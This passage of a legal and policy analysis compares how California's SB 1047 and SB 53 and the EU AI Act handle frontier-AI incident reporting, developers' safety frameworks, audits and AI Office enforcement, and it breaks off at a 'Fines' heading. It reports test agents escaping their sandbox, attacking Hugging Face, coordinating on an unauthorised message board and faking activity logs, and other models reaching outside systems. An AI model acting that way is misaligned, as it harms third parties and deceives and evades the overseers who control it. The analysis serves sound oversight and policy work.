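- *Loss of control:* loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception:* a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

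Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets the deadlines.

| Law or code | Event | Deadline for the first report |
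|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Any safety incident | 72 hours after the developer learns of it or has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
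| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The UK has no statutory definition of a frontier AI incident and no deadline for reporting one. The law firm Fisher Phillips called SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline "aggressive" in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, its comparison of the two California bills, but the Code's deadline for critical infrastructure incidents is shorter.

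The reports also differ in content. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Any follow-up is optional. A report under the Code must include the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and a root cause analysis, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

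### Which words would a regulator have to prove?

| Definition | Parts that facts can settle | Parts that need argument |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, critical harm | Damage of at least $500 million | "Mass casualties"; whether the model materially enabled the harm; comparable severity |
| SB 1047, safety incident | Escape of weights; action without a user's request | Whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
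| SB 53, catastrophic risk | The number of casualties and the cost of the damage, once they exist | Foreseeable and material risk; material contribution; single incident |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Death or bodily injury; access to weights | Loss of control; deception; "materially increased" risk |
| EU, systemic risk | Very little | Significant impact; reasonably foreseeable effects; spread at scale |
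| EU, serious incident | Death | Seriousness; irreversibility; breach of rights obligations; indirect causation |

Causation is easier to show in Europe because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm caused "directly or indirectly", which allows for other people's decisions between the model's output and the harm. The Commission takes this view in its draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, to which the same definition applies. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a faulty medical analysis that leads to harm only after a clinical decision. But under the draft, interference with fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

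That guidance may not fit frontier models well. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objected that the draft guidance assumes one agent, one occurrence and a simple link between cause and effect. When hundreds of agents share discoveries and divide the work, investigators may be able to show that the group caused the harm but not which agent's action was decisive.

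SB 53 requires a closer link to harm. Its incident categories for model weights and loss of control apply only if the event results in death or injury, and catastrophic risk requires a material contribution, though the statute does not define "material". The catastrophe category also depends on a foreseeable risk, so read literally, it could exclude a disaster that nobody had foreseen. A death caused by loss of control would still qualify under the loss-of-control category.

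"Materially increased" risk is probably the hardest standard in SB 53 to apply. A regulator would need estimates of the risk before and after the event, and some idea of how large an increase is material. The law sets no baseline or method for measuring the change.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and limited private data.

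An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and that 700 joined the attack.

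KQED reported that Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the break-in by itself. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

If all the duties had applied and the deadlines were counted from 20 July, SB 1047's would have fallen on 23 July, the Code's for a cybersecurity breach on 25 July, and SB 53's on 4 August. But an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize the significance of this. Under SB 1047, the failed controls could have counted as an incident by themselves, so the 72-hour reporting period might have started in May. A regulator would then have had to decide whether a company counts as knowing something that one team has seen but its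 managers have not.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic identified all three cases by 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the access.

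The Anthropic cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic is judging its own conduct here, but whether a model escaped or used a connection left open does affect the legal analysis.

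### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the categories covering model weights, catastrophe and loss of control, but whether the case met the deception category is open to dispute.

The weights category does not apply because the incident caused no physical injury. This requirement makes the category very narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category unless somebody was hurt as a result.

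*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the catastrophe category as requiring the casualties or damage specified in the definition of catastrophic risk. The harm to Hugging Face was far below both thresholds, so on this reading it did not qualify.

Agents left their test environment and attacked a company unconnected to the test, which fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" fairly well. SB 53 does not define the phrase, but a regulator would not need to settle its meaning here, since nobody died or suffered bodily injury.

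In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local cites an independent report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique.

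The evaluation exception probably doesn't exempt the case either, because it applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that its designers had contemplated an attack on a real company. The test also measured hacking skill, not whether agents would falsify logs.

The case therefore depends mainly on whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The incident caused limited financial harm, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena add that most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm.

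A contrary reading is reasonable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists evasion of the developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and the incident involved both. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A court might still want a clearer path from the incident to mass harm, but the statute is more open to dispute than Snow's answer suggests.

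It is also unclear whether the internal model counts as a frontier model. OpenAI says only that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and public data do not show whether its training took more than 10^26 operations. If it did not, SB 53 would have encouraged, but not required, a report on what the model did, however serious the harm.

The Anthropic cases are easier to classify. They caused no reported injuries, and there is little basis for saying that the models deceived Anthropic, because they used a connection it had left open by mistake. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these cases either. A Cal OES spokesperson told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

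State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it gave several grounds for reporting an incident. The text supports him on most points. The agents acted in ways no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed, and neither ground required deception or injury. But the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and the model had to meet the bill's tests for compute and cost. Wiener is probably right, mainly because "demonstrably" is a lower bar than "materially", but OpenAI could have disputed the point.

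### Was it a serious incident under the AI Act?

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not fit the case much better. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026) applies each part of it. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. SB 53 defines property as tangible or intangible, so damage to data can count towards its $1 billion damage threshold.

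The definition fits general-purpose models poorly because legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use. They added the chapter on these models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and did not adapt the definition.

The Commission's guidelines try to fix this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. A company could argue that this covers only attacks on the model. Bastians and Herbosch reply that when a model exfiltrates itself, the model is the one carrying out the breach, and that the Code treats cyber offences by models as a systemic risk. Their reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty, but the statute has a closed list of harms, and the guidelines in effect add another. A court could decide that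 only the legislature may add to the list.

OpenAI's reporting shows how unsettled the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents is. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it also filed a report about agents that had taken over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. But it filed no formal report on an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission confirmed this to Euractiv, whose *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. On the public facts, it is hard to find a definition of a reportable incident that covers the wiki but not RubyGems.

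### The dispute over unreleased models

The AI Act's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, sets out the narrow reading, in which this exemption covers the testing and the reporting duty is tied to market access. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the conduct of a research model that it never meant to release.

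Opponents point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The Act's aims support this argument better than its text does, because the text defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

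The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This position is already in its guidelines for internal use that is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU. A company could argue that testing an unreleased research model meets neither condition. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption covers such incidents.

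The argument that best fits the Hugging Face case depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. A model can trigger the reporting duty by contributing only indirectly to a serious incident, so Sol's involvement could be enough by itself. Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI would then have to describe every model that played a significant role, including the unreleased one, because leaving it out would omit the main cause.

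This argument is persuasive, but it relies on a coincidence of dates and on the second model's involvement. No released model took part in the attack in Anthropic's case with the internal research model, so if the narrow reading is correct, the duty did not apply to that case. The AI Office is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and the Office's findings may show which reading it adopts.

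### Models that stay inside the company

The problem is likely to grow. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own models, and to use more capable versions internally than they sell. These models may also run with fewer safeguards during tests. A law that applies only once a model is released therefore gives officials no information during a period when the risk may be highest.

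SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU AI Act does. It applies as soon as a developer starts to train a frontier model, even if the developer has no plans to release it, and the incident form includes a question about internal use. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In its proposals to amend SB 53, LawAI calls this requirement flawed because a developer that assesses these risks less thoroughly has less to send.

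The California and EU laws have opposite gaps. SB 53 clearly applies to an internal frontier model but excludes most incidents that cause no injury. The Commission's reading of the AI Act includes a serious cyberattack without injury, but the Act may not apply to the model that carried it out. SB 1047 would have done better on both counts, because it covered models from before training and did not require harm to have occurred. The UK has no reporting duty for any model, released or not.

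*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, concludes that California must ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's executive order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that includes cases like Hugging Face.

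LawAI proposes listing events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report an autonomous cyberattack, the theft of unreleased weights or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, without proof of injury or increased risk. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, regardless of a model's compute total. These changes would remove most of the arguments about the Hugging Face case.

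It could also produce many reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks, and some of those attempts could count as circumventing a control. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that companies could combine and anonymise. The state would still have to decide which escapes need a report within days and which can wait for the next quarterly summary.

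## What must developers do, and who audits whether they did it?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the AI Act take different approaches to managing risk before an incident occurs. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out the steps for doing so. Only SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit of the developer's compliance. The UK imposes none of these duties, and AISI tests models only when developers cooperate.

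### Reasonable care under SB 1047

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer's duties began before training, when it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to carry out a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. The definition excluded copies on other people's computers, so the shutdown rule did not prevent a company from publishing its model's weights.

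Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

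Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, where a court asks what a careful person would have done in the defendant's position. SB 1047 listed four considerations for the court: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk. Comparing protocols would have been fairly easy, since the bill required all of these developers to publish theirs with limited redactions. The comparison would also have helped a careless developer if the other developers were careless too, though the bill made none of the considerations conclusive.

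Under SB 1047, a developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of the market price of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a training run that cost $139 million, the maximum fines would have been about $14 million and $42 million. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, such as a late protocol, the Attorney General could still have asked for a court order. The Attorney General could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages. The bill left other laws intact, so victims could still have sued for negligence.

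### A self-written framework under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. Third-party assessment is another topic, but a developer could apparently comply by writing that it uses no third parties.

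The company must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. In it, a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

A missing document is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check the company's website. A failure to follow the framework is harder to prove, since much of the relevant conduct happens inside the company. A violation of the ban on materially false or misleading statements is harder still, because the ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a case may depend on what staff knew at the time.

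This exemption covers only statements. SB 53 has no good-faith defence for a company that fails to follow its own framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. The company's good faith might reduce the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring objective and specific protocols, so that a third party could readily tell whether the developer had followed them. An early version of SB 53 also required "specific detail", according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee. The enacted law has no equivalent requirement.

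### The EU's assessment cycle

The AI Act itself gives little detail on how to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Most of it is in the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a cycle that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The Code's four specified risks are always on the list, and the company adds any others that it finds.
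2. Analyse each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its likelihood and severity.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria and risk tiers from the company's own framework.
4. If it is not acceptable, add safety or security measures and assess the risk again.

The framework must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted version for five years, but California's Attorney General would have to rely on other laws to obtain it.

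At least once a year after release, a signatory must also assess whether it has followed its framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them. These records could be valuable evidence in an enforcement case, but the company makes the assessment itself, so they will omit any failure it overlooks.

Some breaches of the Code would be easy to identify, such as releasing a model without a full assessment. The duty to have a "state-of-the-art" framework is much harder to enforce. The Code defines this term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). To prove a breach, the Commission would have to establish what counted as the forefront when the company wrote its framework.

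Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act either, according to Samwald and colleagues. The Commission could therefore accept that a company completed every step in the Code and still find that it had left a serious risk in place.

| Duty | What would show a breach | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed), reasonable care | Weaker safeguards than a careful developer would have used | Test records, other developers' protocols, expert testimony |
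| SB 53, publish a framework and transparency reports | A missing document or topic | The company's website |
| SB 53, follow the framework | A required step that the company did not take | System cards, internal records, staff testimony |
| SB 53, no misleading statements | A material falsehood without a reasonable good-faith basis | Internal messages and test results |
| AI Act, assess and mitigate systemic risk | A missing or inadequate assessment, or an unacceptable risk at release | The full framework, reports to the AI Office, internal records |

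### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegations concern the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project says OpenAI did not publish the risk ratings its framework called for, including one for loss of control.

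OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The company designates it as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document covers the Code's four specified risks, including loss of control. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory.

For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but not as well as human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model works at about the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

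Forlini reported that OpenAI's system cards for the three releases do not mention these tiers and have no sections for the four categories. The cards rate GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra announced that it was the first OpenAI model to reach that policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

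OpenAI told Fortune, which published Forlini's report, that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI had described how the two documents relate in much the same way when it published the newer one.

In its framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory except for risks from AI self-improvement. It did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. Forlini describes a stronger commitment than OpenAI made, in which every new model is assessed in four categories and given a tier in each.

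OpenAI was firmer in other passages. It stated without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It also committed to documenting the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and to publishing details when a model launches.

These passages put OpenAI in a difficult position on loss of control. If it assessed Astra for this risk under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have departed from the framework. OpenAI could answer that the system card covered the substance under other headings. It could also argue that assigning a tier was not practicable, but that would not explain why there was no assessment at all.

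The complaint about cybersecurity is weaker. OpenAI's description of the Critical level closely matches Tier 3 of the newer framework. Both describe a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, so a reader of the safety overview learned roughly what they would have learned from a tier number.

A court would have to decide whether statements such as "we estimate" are binding commitments or only descriptions of current practice, how much discretion "where appropriate and practicable" gives the company, and whether a rating under a different policy is enough. If OpenAI disputed that the law applied, the Attorney General would need to prove that each model's training took more than 10^26 operations.

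The size of the penalty is also uncertain because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, but $12 million if each of the 12 missing categories counted separately.

### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, before OpenAI published the newer framework. OpenAI had rated this coding model "High" for cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment.

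OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model.

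Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued, according to Fortune, that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

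The dispute is partly about what the framework means, which a court can interpret, and partly about whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is a technical question. OpenAI had not decided in advance which test would answer that question. A condition does little to restrain a release if the company can clarify it in the same report that announces the release.

The Midas Project claims that the major AI companies consistently set aside their safety commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this issue and selects the cases itself, so its list cannot replace an audit. But SB 53 does not provide for an auditor who could confirm or reject its findings.

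### How California dropped the audit

SB 1047 would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report would have had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, identify any failures, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

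The Government Operations Agency was to write binding rules for these audits, with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models. The rules had to be at least consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. They were not due until January 2027, so for up to a year auditors would have had to rely on "best practices", though the field had few.

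The clause on penalties for auditors also appears to have cited the wrong paragraph. It referred to the paragraph on the developer's duty to publish the report, rather than the next one, which banned auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations. A separate clause on intentional violations would probably have covered the gap.

Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, to start in 2030, but removed it within two months. Auditors would have checked whether the developer followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions. The developer would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days.

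The July analysis for the California Assembly explained the long delay by citing public comments on the draft report of the governor's working group. The commenters described an immature market for outside evaluators, a lack of evaluation standards, and barriers to getting access to models. The committee's staff still favoured a mandate. They compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and argued that government should help create a market that serves the public when economic forces don't create one.

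A September analysis for the California Assembly lists removing the audits among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

The audit market was immature, which was a good reason to delay audits but a weaker reason to drop them. A fixed date in 2030 would have given firms a reason to train auditors and develop methods. Without that date, demand for audits depends on voluntary reviews and other laws.

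### The EU's outside evaluators

The EU Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators evaluate their models, according to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which summarises the chapter's Appendix 3.5. A signatory is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

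The first exception spares a company from repeating tests for a minor update. It depends partly on whether the model performs comparably on benchmarks, which may miss a change in how it behaves when it works unsupervised. The second exception makes the requirement easiest to avoid when qualified evaluators are scarce, which is the situation that worried California's legislators.

Evidence from any evaluation is weaker if the model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this ability, when a tester prompts for it, under even its lowest tier for loss of control. An evaluation also covers less than an audit. An outside tester may find that a model can help someone build a cyberweapon, but that result does not show whether the company applied the safeguards in its framework, reported the result to senior managers, or broke its own criteria by releasing the model. Under the Code, the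 company checks these matters itself each year. The AI Office can also evaluate models, but that depends on its staff and priorities.

OpenAI writes in its public framework that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, which makes even outside evaluation sound optional. OpenAI has signed the Code, which commits it to more than this. The full framework it must give the AI Office may be firmer than the public summary.

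### Could an auditor do the job today?

A compliance audit needs criteria that two competent auditors would apply the same way. OpenAI's framework contains some. The company promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months, to publish material changes within 30 days, and to consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. An auditor could check all these promises using dated documents.

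The most important decisions are harder to check. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of the available evidence to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it accepts the remaining risk after applying "appropriate safety margins". An auditor could confirm that the right people made these decisions and recorded their reasons, but could not tell whether they decided correctly without an agreed measure of the risk or the margin.

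Existing technical standards cover part of the work. OpenAI is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Auditors could therefore use established methods to examine how a developer protects its model weights. For risk management, OpenAI cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Both help an organisation set up a process, but neither specifies how much help with a biological weapon is too much or which test would measure it.

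METR's example framework is a more specific starting point. It combines requirements from the Code and SB 53 with best practices, and it compares the results of risk assessments with defined tiers. If several companies adopted a common structure like this, an auditor could compare them. However, METR is a research organisation, and no company has to use its framework.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a bill that would require AI auditors to enrol with the state from January 2027, pay a fee and disclose their protocols before they conduct a covered audit. Auditors would also have to follow generally accepted industry standards. However, the bill covers only audits that another state statute requires. SB 53 requires none, so AB 1405 would not by itself require frontier developers to be audited.

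Another proposal, analysed by the California Assembly, would have a state agency publish an "advanced safety standard" with criteria for deciding whether an AI system or model substantially exceeds the minimum requirements. Frontier auditors could eventually use this standard in their assessments, but the agency would have to publish it first.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have hired its own auditor, and the agency's rules were supposed to ensure the auditor's independence. Independence is hard to secure in such a small field, where experts move between the relevant organisations. In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer and colleagues disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and a member of their advisory group has joined OpenAI. This does not show that the report is biased, but an audit regime would need rules on recent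 employment and financial ties.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for companies of this size. Assuming an audit costs $5 million, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share from the largest developers. Time may be a bigger problem. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra within about three months, and a yearly audit would have examined at least some of those release decisions long after customers began using the models.

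## Can the EU AI Office enforce the rules?

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it began sending formal requests for information. By early December it had announced no stronger action against any provider. The office is part of the European Commission, which makes the binding decisions. The office has extensive legal powers, but only a little over 40 people work in its AI safety unit.

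| Power | Main condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | In use since 24 August |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The information received is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
| Required measures (Article 93) | Non-compliance or a serious systemic risk | None announced |
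| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | None announced |

### Requests and evaluations

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that a provider must keep under the Act, and any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for any errors or omissions. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

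The AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do so to assess compliance if the provider's information was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. When investigating a systemic risk, it does not have to request information from the provider first.

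The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 lets officials request the same access for these tests as the provider's own employees have, including access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials can set minimum connection speeds so that a company cannot frustrate a test by slowing the connection. They can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what they did.

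Switching off logging stops a company from learning which questions the testers asked, but the logs could also help detect theft of the model. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called for the draft regulation to better protect models' security and companies' rights of defence. The final text allows officials to switch off logging only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Outside experts must maintain security protocols throughout their appointment.

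### Measures, dialogue and commitments

If the AI Office finds non-compliance or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows it to require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk, as Lawfare explains. At most, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could comply by cutting off European customers. A company that has published its model's weights could remove the download but could not retrieve the copies people already have.

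The procedural regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens a case, including an order that keeps a model off the market. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. A provider would probably challenge such an order in court. The regulation is based on two clauses of the Act that let the Commission set out the arrangements for evaluations and for fines, and a court might doubt that rules on procedure can create a power to block a model.

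At each stage leading up to a fine, the AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. This is a formal discussion of the issue, such as the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

A dialogue about measures can end in a settlement. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company whose agents had escaped from a test could commit to running all its hacking tests on computers with no internet connection. Lawfare compares this to the procedure in EU competition law that lets companies resolve an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

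The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments, if those commitments prove ineffective, if the Commission's decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This makes a settlement enforceable, as long as the AI Office keeps checking whether the company is honouring it.

### Fines

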